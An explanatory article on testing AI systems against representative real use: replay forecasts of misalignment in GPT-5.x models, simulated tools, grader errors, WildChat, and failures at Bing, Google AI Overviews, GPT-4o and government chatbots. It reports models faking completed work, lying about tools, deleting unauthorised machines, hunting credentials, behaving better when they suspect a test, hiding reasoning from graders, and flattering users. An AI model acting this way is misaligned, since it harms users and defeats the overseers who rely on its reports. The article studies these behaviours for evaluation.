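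That is one success with one fairly common fault, and the researchers call it limited evidence. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. This makes it unlikely that a new fault affected more than about 3 turns in 100,000, but only if the auditor never misses a fault that appears at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 study was in the forecast for calculator hacking. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast implied that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it became three times as common as with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

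### What the preregistration covered

A preregistration is a dated public record of researchers' predictions and how they will judge those predictions. It prevents researchers from choosing a favourable test after seeing the results. Williams and colleagues filed theirs on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, but the forecasts they reported are not the ones they filed that day.

After the release, the team made the test setting more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same list of faults, comparison dates and statistical tests. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April. They then found two mistakes. A programming error had made the difficult prompts look like a worse guide than they were. A copying error had done the same to the old rates by giving GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. Correcting both made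 replay compare less favourably.

| Version of the analysis | Replay better than GPT-5.2's rates | Replay better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before the release | 11 of 20 faults (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 faults (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing the real rates | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, after seeing the real rates | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

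Only the first row contains forecasts that the team made before the release, and they did not clearly beat either simpler method. The second row is still a fair test, since the team had not seen the outcomes. The researchers warn against treating the last figure, 0.047, as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the real rates. OpenAI's shorter announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered without mentioning the revision.

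### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users send different messages, or because the model behaves differently in the test setting than in the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations, which they could do only after the release:

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ own replay) × (own replay ÷ forecast)

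"Own replay" is the fault rate in that extra run. The two rates in the first factor share the same model and mix of conversations, so any difference beyond chance comes from the test setting. The two rates in the second factor share the same model and setting, so the difference comes from the prefixes. Suppose the shop forecasts 10 rude replies per 100,000 turns, finds 15 when it replays the new model on its own conversations, and sees 60 in real use. The forecast is too low by a factor of 6, which is a factor of 4 from the test setting multiplied by 1.5 from the prefixes. The two factors can also partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

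The largest errors came mostly from the test setting. If the setting had matched the live product perfectly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than about 2.5-fold. The setting must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues had generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they suspect this was the main cause. They have since corrected it.

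This result supports the assumption that past users resemble future ones, at least for models released a few months apart. It is weak evidence about a release that changes what people use the product for. If the shop's new assistant could also book repairs, the old log would contain no conversations in which a customer tries to book one.

The age of the log also matters. The rate of a typical fault varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during those periods, so users may not have caused all the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have been better. If the shop plans a January release, the choice is harder, because its December log will be more recent but last January's will include more people returning presents.

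### When one reply is enough

In a replayed conversation, the new model continues from replies the old model wrote. A customer may already be angry because of something the old model said. In real use, the new model would have written those earlier replies itself, and it might have kept her calm or made her even angrier.

The split of errors partly tests how much this matters. GPT-5.4's own conversations include its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, while the prefixes used for the forecast include GPT-5.2's replies and the reactions to those. Any effect of this difference on the fault rates is part of the prefix error, which never exceeded about 2.5-fold. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

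A rate per turn can still miss harm that accumulates. Each grader labelled only the last reply, and a reply that seems acceptable by itself might be the fiftieth to encourage someone to confide in ChatGPT and nobody else. Emotional reliance was three times as common with GPT-5.4 as replay had forecast. The prefixes alone can't explain an error that large, so the test setting must have contributed, but the published figures don't show how.

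### Replaying an agent that uses tools

Matching the live product is much harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. The files have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the new model issues a command, the simulator writes what the command would have returned. The simulator can use the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services. It can also run commands on the copied code.

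They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared one real and one simulated continuation of a session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no help, and 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help. Guessing would give 50%.

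The result shows that this judge couldn't tell the difference, though another might. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and the team had adjusted the instructions for both the judge and the simulator over eight rounds. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions was a more useful check, and it gave rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones.

The original conversation is also less helpful when the new model acts differently from the old one. If the shop's old assistant looked up order 48213 and the new one does the same, the simulator can return the recorded result, but it may have to invent one if the new assistant checks the courier's website instead.

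### Graders that are wrong in the same way twice

The check after release can't reveal most grading errors, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the result. Suppose a fault affects 10 turns in 100,000, and the grader finds every case but also wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000. It will report about 20 cases per 100,000. The forecast could then match the rate measured after release, even though both are twice the true rate.

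OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 system card that its labels may be imprecise for rare faults and that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced one safety score to requests to translate disallowed text, and its policies permit such translation.

Graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's chain of thought. If a model falsely claims to have finished a task, its reasoning may show whether the false claim was deliberate. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, included less incriminating information in its reasoning than earlier models did. If that continues, a falling forecast of misbehaviour could mean that the model misbehaves less or that the grader detects less of its misbehaviour.

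### Later releases

OpenAI used replay before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and again for GPT-5.6 in July. By July, it had changed its software so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. It did replay GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compare the results with the real rates. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour.

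For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through both Sol and GPT-5.5 and compared the results. If the test setting distorts both models' rates equally, the distortion cancels. The comparison predicted about 30% fewer false claims of completed work from Sol and no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many faults at once. At that threshold, about one in ten unchanged faults could appear to have changed.

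Real use gave some support to one forecast for coding agents. In replayed employee sessions, Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, than GPT-5.5 did. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Sol, it saw an increase of similar size. In one case, Sol could not find the three remote machines that a user had allowed it to delete, so it deleted three others instead.

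OpenAI replayed 54,218 employee tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. Astra received 34 flags for severe actions, compared with 73 for Sol, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more common.

Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI notes that the 0.76% figure is not directly comparable because several models produced the original sessions. In the earlier ChatGPT replays, GPT-5.2 had shown no more awareness than in real use. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, but this would not exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

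The safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card describe replay only for employees' coding sessions and include no forecast for ChatGPT like the one for GPT-5.6. OpenAI warns that these results are a better guide to risks inside the company than to what the public will experience. Employees are again substituting for other users, although these sessions came from their own work.

### Who is missing from the log

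The ChatGPT sample also left out people who had not let OpenAI use their data, and temporary chats, which aren't saved to the user's history. It also excluded API traffic, which comes from software that other companies have built on OpenAI's models. The shop's customer conversations would probably count as API traffic.

These omissions may affect the fault rates. People asking about a divorce or a symptom may be more likely to choose a temporary chat or refuse permission, and a bad answer could do particular harm in those conversations. The check after release can't detect this problem because it excludes the same people, so a forecast could match the measured rate exactly and still be wrong for enterprise customers.

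Some of the omissions protect people's privacy, and including everyone would remove that protection. The researchers published only overall rates, and permission to use a conversation to improve a model is much narrower than permission to publish it. OpenAI therefore can't give the log to a university or a regulator, though either might be best placed to check the company's forecasts.

As a result, OpenAI chose the sample, wrote the graders and measured the outcomes. The preregistration lets outsiders check when OpenAI made its forecasts for GPT-5.4, but they have to trust the company's count of what happened afterwards. A business can replay its own log without OpenAI's help, and some products already make part of this easy. Intercom, for example, lets its clients test its agent on past customer questions. An outside researcher needs conversations whose owners have agreed to make them public.

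### WildChat as a public substitute

The largest part of OpenAI's evidence on public data comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They used the models for free through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and in return agreed to the release of their conversations.

There are reasons to expect WildChat to be a poor guide to ChatGPT in 2026. People who want free access and don't mind having their conversations published may ask about different things than paying customers do. The conversations are also two to three years old, and most are short. In the sample used in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about 67% had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

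Even so, forecasts based on WildChat were useful. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the fault rates with those in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault in 63.9% of comparisons. That is better than chance, but a developer using them to choose between two models would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

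Sheahan and Carroll also found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use. The WildChat conversations were with much older models, so they contained no examples of the fault to copy, but an old question that needed some arithmetic was enough to trigger it.

The forecasts were much worse for the six faults most closely connected with agents, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work as complete. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other faults, but an average error of only 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment faults, which include these six. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, and a few very large errors may account for the 37. WildChat conversations involve little work with tools, so a model has few chances to lie about them.

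Another disadvantage for outside researchers is that companies seldom let them read a model's full chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues repeated the WildChat test with graders that could not see it, the average error for misalignment faults rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the forecasts became much worse for one fault, hiding uncertainty, where a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

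### The agreement with Petri

Because WildChat is public, researchers can also use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers. They had GPT-5.4 flag any reply containing something it judged misaligned, without giving it a fixed list of faults, and ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged.

They compared this ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models very differently. Petri generates whole conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining human oversight. For the eleven models in both sets of results, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

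One explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal a model's general tendencies. A model that often misleads people about small matters might also be more likely to deceive them when the stakes are high. If so, an easy-to-run test on public conversations could give early warning of dangers it doesn't directly measure.

Sheahan and Carroll's other explanation, which they call more cautious, is that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures, such as making things up or complying too readily with bad requests. The two methods would then agree because both measure a model's general quality. If so, the correlation would not show that WildChat can be used to detect a model's willingness to undermine oversight, and Petri's overall score might not isolate that behaviour either. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Comparing WildChat results with Petri's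 separate scores for deception and for ordinary errors might help to decide.

The release dates of the models may also explain some of the agreement. Both methods showed similar trends over time. If newer models generally do better on any safety test, even two unrelated tests will rank a mix of old and new models in much the same order. Comparing models released in the same month would be a stricter test of whether the methods agree.

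The judge could also have favoured OpenAI's models, because they follow policies similar to its own. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with an older judge, o3, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed places. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better test of favouritism.

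## Failures after release and whether a representative test would have caught them

A fault can reach the public even if the test set was representative. The developer may have missed the fault by chance, measured the wrong thing, or seen the fault and released the system anyway. To find out whether the test population was the problem, we can imagine replacing it with a random sample of real use, no larger than the developer could have checked and judged by the measures available at the time. If this sample would probably have revealed the fault, the test population was the problem. Otherwise, a more representative one would not have helped.

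The answer depends on three quantities: the share of real conversations that contain the fault (f), the chance that the developer's measures flag the fault when it occurs (d), and the number of conversations in the sample (n). The chance of catching the fault at least once is:

1 − (1 − f × d)^n

This is the earlier detection formula with d added. Suppose the shop's assistant gives the wrong refund deadline in 0.5% of conversations, and the shop can check 1,000. If its grader compares every deadline with the returns policy, d is close to 1 and the chance of catching the fault is 99%. If the grader checks only for politeness, d is 0 and checking more conversations won't help.

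A fault can reach the public for at least four reasons:

- The test never included the input that causes the fault. For example, nobody in the shop's test asked about a parcel to Norway.
- The test users behaved too well. They asked about missing parcels but always gave the order number.
- The developer saw the fault but did not measure it, or did not act on it.
- Use changed after release. Customers started asking the shop's assistant for medical advice, which nobody had done during testing.

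A random sample of real use would include both the Norwegian parcel and the customer without an order number. Sampling would not help a shop that ignores the failures it reveals. If use changes after the release, a sample drawn beforehand will miss the new requests, and a later one would come too late. A fault can also be too rare to appear in any sample the developer could afford, in which case only a stress test is likely to find it.

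The Google Buzz test probably lacked the relevant input, since employees had little to hide in their contacts. The Pittsburgh bus service is a clearer example of test users behaving too well. One system never wrongly told speech researchers that a bus wasn't running, but it did so in about 18% of passengers' calls. A random sample of 16 passengers' calls would have had a 96% chance of including the error.

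### Bing and long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chat version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. The chatbot threatened some of them and told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, said that Bing could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company thought that the model lost track of which question it was answering in long sessions and sometimes copied the user's tone.

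Microsoft had tested Bing extensively. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes red teams, other testers who looked for weaknesses without attacking the system, and a simulated user. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, the simulated user acted them out, and GPT-4 labelled the results. The templates could cover only the dangers the experts had thought of. Microsoft says it learned during the preview about the problem with very long sessions. Mollman's *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (2023) quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as saying that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

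Long conversations were not especially rare. According to a Microsoft spokesperson in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023), 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Microsoft said in a second post about the new Bing that about 1% had 50 or more. If the company counted both sides' messages, 15 questions would make about 30 messages, so between 1% and 10% of conversations were long enough to cause trouble.

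A random sample of 300 complete conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one with 50 or more messages. Most conversations that long presumably stayed civil. If one in 20 of them turned hostile, the fault would have affected one conversation in 2,000 overall, and Microsoft would have needed a sample of about 6,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. That was feasible, because Microsoft already used GPT-4 to label conversations in bulk, although a grader looking for harmful content might have flagged a threat and missed a declaration of love. An unrepresentative test population therefore probably contributed to the failure. Knowing how long the test conversations were would help to settle the question, but Microsoft has not said.

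Real users may also have encountered the fault before the preview. Microsoft had been testing an earlier chatbot, Sydney, in India since late 2020. In November 2022, a user there, Deepa Gupta, posted on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those from the following February, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reported that the company had spent months trying to fix such responses.

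So Scott's claim is hard to accept for the hostile tone, even if it holds for a laboratory in the narrow sense. The forum posts don't show who at Microsoft knew what. Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to Gupta's post, noted that the company's representative on the forum seemed to have no idea what was going on. A complaint like Gupta's can be public for months without reaching anyone who decides whether to release the product.

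Some of the long conversations may have resulted from the launch. A few people chatted for two hours, and Microsoft said it had not fully envisioned that people would use Bing for social entertainment. The company limited sessions to five turns, then gradually raised the limit, which reached 30 in June 2023, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. That September, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin informally remarked that "nobody hits 30", as Search Engine Roundtable reported, though people may have learned to keep their chats short under the earlier limits. Still, a sample from a quieter month might have contained far fewer of the conversations that caused trouble in February.

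### AI Overviews and questions nobody had asked

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's search engine writes above its usual results. Google extended them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within days people were sharing absurd examples. One answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" using a satirical article, and another suggested glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google says in *AI Overviews* that many other screenshots were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy.

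Google had tested the summaries on samples of typical searches and a share of live search traffic, which is much of what our hypothetical test would involve. It found them about as accurate as an older feature that quotes an answer from a website. But practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, so even a carefully drawn random sample of searches would almost certainly have left the question out.

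Google later reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview produced content that broke its policies, such as potentially harmful or obscene material. A tester would need at least 21 million unique queries to have a 95% chance of seeing one such case. An automatic grader could check that many overviews, but if it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 acceptable ones, it would raise about 700 false alarms for every real case.

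Policy violations are only some of the errors, however. Someone whose cheese keeps sliding off their pizza might well ask about it, and overviews that repeat forum jokes as fact could give wrong answers to many ordinary questions. If this happened on one query in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 would have had a 95% chance of including a case. Google has not published the rate, so we can't tell whether the pizza answer was a sampling failure. The rocks answer was not a sampling failure, but a tester could have found the weakness by deliberately writing nonsensical questions about topics on which the web has little except satire.

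People's searches also changed after AI Overviews was released. Google saw new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, which would have been pointless before. It responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of such questions and limits on satire and on advice from forums. It also showed the summaries less often. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low* cites figures from the marketing company BrightEdge showing a fall from 11% of queries to 7% in June 2024.

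Ordinary searches have changed more slowly. Google was already seeing longer and more complex questions in May 2024, and its head of search later wrote that people could now ask questions they could never ask before (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). A test set of searches from before AI Overviews would therefore represent today's searches less well, even if it was a perfect random sample when it was collected.

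### The GPT-4o update that won its A/B test

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists reports that it praised a joke business idea and supported a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. The company changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday.

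The update had done well with real users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the *New York Times*. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested those on some of its users. The version that did best was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

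The team that handled ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to continue conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. In both accounts, experts noticed something that the scores didn't show, and the company released the update because users had liked it.

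The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. None of these would register flattery as a fault, and flattery would probably improve some of them. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a measure of it in 2022. With the measures OpenAI had, d was close to zero or the fault even improved the score, so a larger random sample would have made the company more confident in the wrong choice.

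With the right measure, a small sample might have been enough. Suppose graders would have called 5% of the old version's conversations excessively flattering and 10% of the new version's. Checking about 430 conversations from each would have given OpenAI an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The real rates are unknown, but people noticed the change so quickly that excessive flattery can't have been very rare.

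The trial may also have been too short. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Someone might enjoy praise at first and tire of it within days. But public complaints began almost immediately after release, so many people noticed the problem without longer use. They could also compare their experiences once everyone had the update, whereas someone in an A/B test may not know that their version is unusual. OpenAI has not published the trial's length, so it is hard to judge how much the length mattered.

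OpenAI has not said how it chose the users either. If it chose them at random, they should have included vulnerable people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, the company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of about 4,300 users would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and a trial with 500,000 users would include about 350. The rate comes from a different model, and OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT had caused the symptoms. Some mental health professionals thought the company was understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

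Even if 350 people in serious difficulty had all disliked the update, approval would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points, and some of them might have liked it very much. OpenAI could have found these people only by looking for distress in their conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

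An A/B test also can't detect a fault that both versions share equally. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. If each update is slightly more flattering than the last, each comparison shows only a small change, and restoring the previous version undoes only the latest change.

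OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged outside verification. GPT-5 was less validating, and experts told the *New York Times* that it was safer. However, the head of a Stanford laboratory that tested it said it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

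### Why users approve of bad answers

Real users can judge whether an answer is pleasant or easy to follow, but they often can't judge whether it is correct or good for them. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly promises a customer a full refund. The customer believes the promise and honestly rates the answer with a thumbs up, then learns it was wrong a week later when the shop refuses to pay.

A rater's stake in the answer can also distort the rating. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant has more reason to prefer the answer "yes" than a stranger reading the same exchange.

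OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether the update was good. It believes that adding these ratings to the training reward, along with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

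A system can also get high approval despite serious faults, because most users never encounter them. In the same week that some users received threats from Bing, 71% of the ratings of its answers were positive. A shop should still ask customers for feedback, because only they can say whether an answer solved their problem. But it also needs someone to check the promised refund against its policy, and it can ask customers again after the refund was due.

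### Government chatbots with known faults

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British public services using official guidance. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots, one on the web with 10,136 people and one in a mobile app with 641. Participants asked about 26,500 questions in total. In the web pilot, the system sometimes gave no answer because it couldn't confidently answer a question as phrased. The developers then let it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Well-phrased test questions can hide this kind of fault, but the pilot with members of the public revealed it before the wider release.

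*GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) reported that the government released the chatbot to all users of the app in May 2026. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* says that *The Times* tested it and raised concerns, including about an exchange on tax-free childcare. But the developers had already reported an accuracy of 90%. At that rate, anyone who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer.

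An inaccurate answer at launch was therefore not evidence that the test was unrepresentative. The developers had sampled real questions, measured the errors and judged the remaining ones acceptable. People can reasonably object to that decision, particularly because average accuracy gives a missing detail about library cards the same weight as bad advice about childcare money. The developers say inaccurate answers have often covered only part of the question, but they don't say how many of the errors could cost someone money.

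In a follow-up survey for the pilots, 73% of app users found the chatbot useful. The survey appears to have had only 45 responses, which would make the margin of error about 13 points. The accuracy score is better evidence of whether the answers were right, because subject experts and automated tools compared them with published guidance.

Canada's tax agency also knew that its chatbot, Charlie, made many mistakes. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025) reports that Charlie was at one point 70% accurate in internal testing. The agency introduced a generative AI version in November 2025 and reported that it was about 90% accurate in tests before release. According to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), the agency said it would have to review every transcript to determine precisely how many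 questions the new version had answered correctly.

That is true of an exact count, but an estimate would be enough for most purposes. If the agency drew 1,000 answers at random and had experts check them, it would know the accuracy to within about two percentage points. Charlie has received more than 18 million questions since its launch, so the agency has plenty of real use to sample.

An audit by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the American tax authority (the IRS), found an even clearer failure of measurement. Since December 2021, the IRS has offered an automated chatbot to people who owe tax or have not filed a return. It gives prepared answers and is much simpler than a language model. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions for which the chatbot gave too little information or did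 not recognise what the user had typed. TIGTA also notes in its recommendations that people could not type questions at all in the Spanish version.

The chatbot had been in public use for more than three years when the auditors reported these problems to the IRS in June 2025. The IRS could have drawn a random sample of real use at any time, but it had no performance measures for the chatbot. Its other chat statistics were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three. The IRS also recorded a live chat as resolved if the employee had referred the person to another department, so even accurate statistics would not have shown whether people got the help they needed.

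By our hypothetical test, the IRS's test population therefore did not cause the failure. The IRS had no measures in place, so d was zero, and more representative users would not have changed the result. The IRS agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations and began correcting the chatbot's answers.

### Avoiding hindsight

Once a fault is public, it is easy to name a test that would have found it, such as asking a search engine about eating rocks. Detection probabilities make it less subjective to judge whether a representative test would have caught the fault, because they depend on how common the fault was, not how obvious it seems afterwards.

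| What the sample needs to include | Rate in use | Random sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger wrongly told that there is no bus | 18% of calls | 16 calls |
| An inaccurate answer from GOV.UK Chat | 10% of answers | 29 answers |
| A Bing conversation of 50 or more messages | 1% of conversations | 299 conversations |
| A ChatGPT user with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users | about 4,300 users |
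| An AI Overview that breaks Google's policies | under 1 in 7 million unique queries | at least 21 million unique queries |

The Bing and ChatGPT rows give the sample size needed to include the right kind of conversation or person, but the fault might not appear even then. All the figures assume that whoever checks the sample recognises every relevant case. If they miss half, the sample has to be about twice as large.

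Developers learn most of these rates only after a release, but they can choose a sample size beforehand and calculate which faults it is likely to reveal. If the shop checks 3,000 conversations, it has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 1,000, provided its measures can detect it. If a much more common fault then reaches customers, the shop should suspect its sample or its measures. If the fault affects one conversation in 100,000, the shop had only a 3% chance of seeing it, so missing it is no evidence that the sample was bad.

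A fault is harder to recognise before anyone has named it. For example, a grader that looked only for known faults could have missed OpenAI's calculator hacking. Expert testers can sense a fault that nobody has named, but they also raise false alarms. If one update in ten is seriously flawed, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones, only 23% of the updates that make them uneasy are flawed.

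If those invented figures were right, OpenAI's decision to trust its other results over its testers would look less careless than it did a week later. But a 23% chance of a serious flaw would still justify delaying the release for a few days to read some conversations. To estimate the real chance, a company would have to record its testers' doubts about every update, including the updates that turned out well.

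Publicly known failures are a biased sample of all failures. Outsiders may never hear of a fault that a developer finds in a pilot and repairs, and they seldom hear of faults that harm people who don't complain. The cases here therefore can't show what share of all failures comes from unrepresentative test sets.

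## Ways to build a more representative test set

A developer can build a more representative test set in eight steps:

1. State who will use the system, what for, and over what period.
2. Find a source of people or requests that reaches those users.
3. Divide the users into groups that the system may serve better or worse.
4. Set a quota for each group, meaning the number of test cases to collect from it.
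5. Collect the cases, giving people as little help as possible.
6. Weight the results so that each group counts according to its share of real use.
7. Compare the result with real use that played no part in building the test.
8. Replace old cases as the users and their requests change.

Choosing a source, setting quotas and weighting mainly reduce the composition difference. The behaviour difference depends mostly on how the developer collects the cases, including whether people bring their own problems. Comparing the test set with real use shows how much error is left, but doesn't reduce either difference.

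### A service with no users yet

Suppose a city is building an assistant for tenants who need help with their rent. The city defines the intended users as everyone who will ask about rent help on its website in the six months after release, and it wants to know what share of their conversations will go wrong. To write this definition, the city has to decide whether to include landlords, or charity workers who ask on a tenant's behalf.

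Nobody has used the assistant yet, but tenants already phone the housing office. Its call records cost little to use and show which problems are common, so they can reduce the composition difference. They reduce the behaviour difference much less, because a caller who mentions "the letter" is talking to a clerk who can ask which letter, and the record may contain only the clerk's summary. The records also leave out tenants who gave up waiting or never called.

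The city therefore runs a pilot. Tenants who come to the housing office can ask the assistant their question first, and a staff member checks the answer before the tenant acts on it. These tenants have their own rent to pay, which a script cannot imitate, so the pilot reduces the difference in behaviour between the people in the test and the people who will use the system. It also takes weeks and a lot of staff time. It will overstate the assistant's performance if staff suggest how to word questions, or if only tenants who are comfortable with computers agree to take part.

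The city sets quotas for three groups and estimates their shares from the call records.

| | Expected share of use | Pilot conversations | Failures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New applicants writing in English | 50% | 150 | 9 (6%) | 1.33 |
| Existing claimants writing in English | 35% | 125 | 15 (12%) | 1.12 |
| Anyone writing in another language | 15% | 125 | 30 (24%) | 0.48 |

If the 400 conversations had matched the expected shares, only 60 would have been in another language, and the margin of error for that group would have been about 11 points instead of 7.5. The larger quota overrepresents the group, so the raw failure rate of 13.5% is too high, and weighting lowers it to 10.8%. The uneven weights reduce precision only slightly here, because the effective sample size is still about 354.

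The expected shares are guesses, though. If only 5% of conversations are in another language, the same results imply a failure rate of 9.2%, and if 30% are, the rate is 13.1%. The city can calculate this range before the release and report it next to the 10.8%.

A staged release replaces the guesses with data. The city opens the assistant to a random 2% of visitors to its rent pages, has experts check a random sample of the conversations, and recalculates the weights from the shares it sees. It chooses the visitors at random because asking for volunteers would bring back self-selection. This is the best data the city can get before full release, since both the people and their behaviour are real. But at a failure rate of 10.8%, about 108 of the first 1,000 conversations will go wrong, so tenants need an easy way to reach a clerk. A release in a quiet month could also miss the questions that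 arrive when the city sends its yearly notices of rent increases.

Simulated users can fill some gaps before the pilot. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes Snowglobe, a simulator for testing customer-service agents that can start from only a description of the agent and its tools. Other models use this description to infer what the agent is for, who might use it and what data those users would have. This can improve coverage with little effort by suggesting a kind of tenant the city had forgotten, but it can't show how many such tenants there are.

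### A shop with a year of conversations

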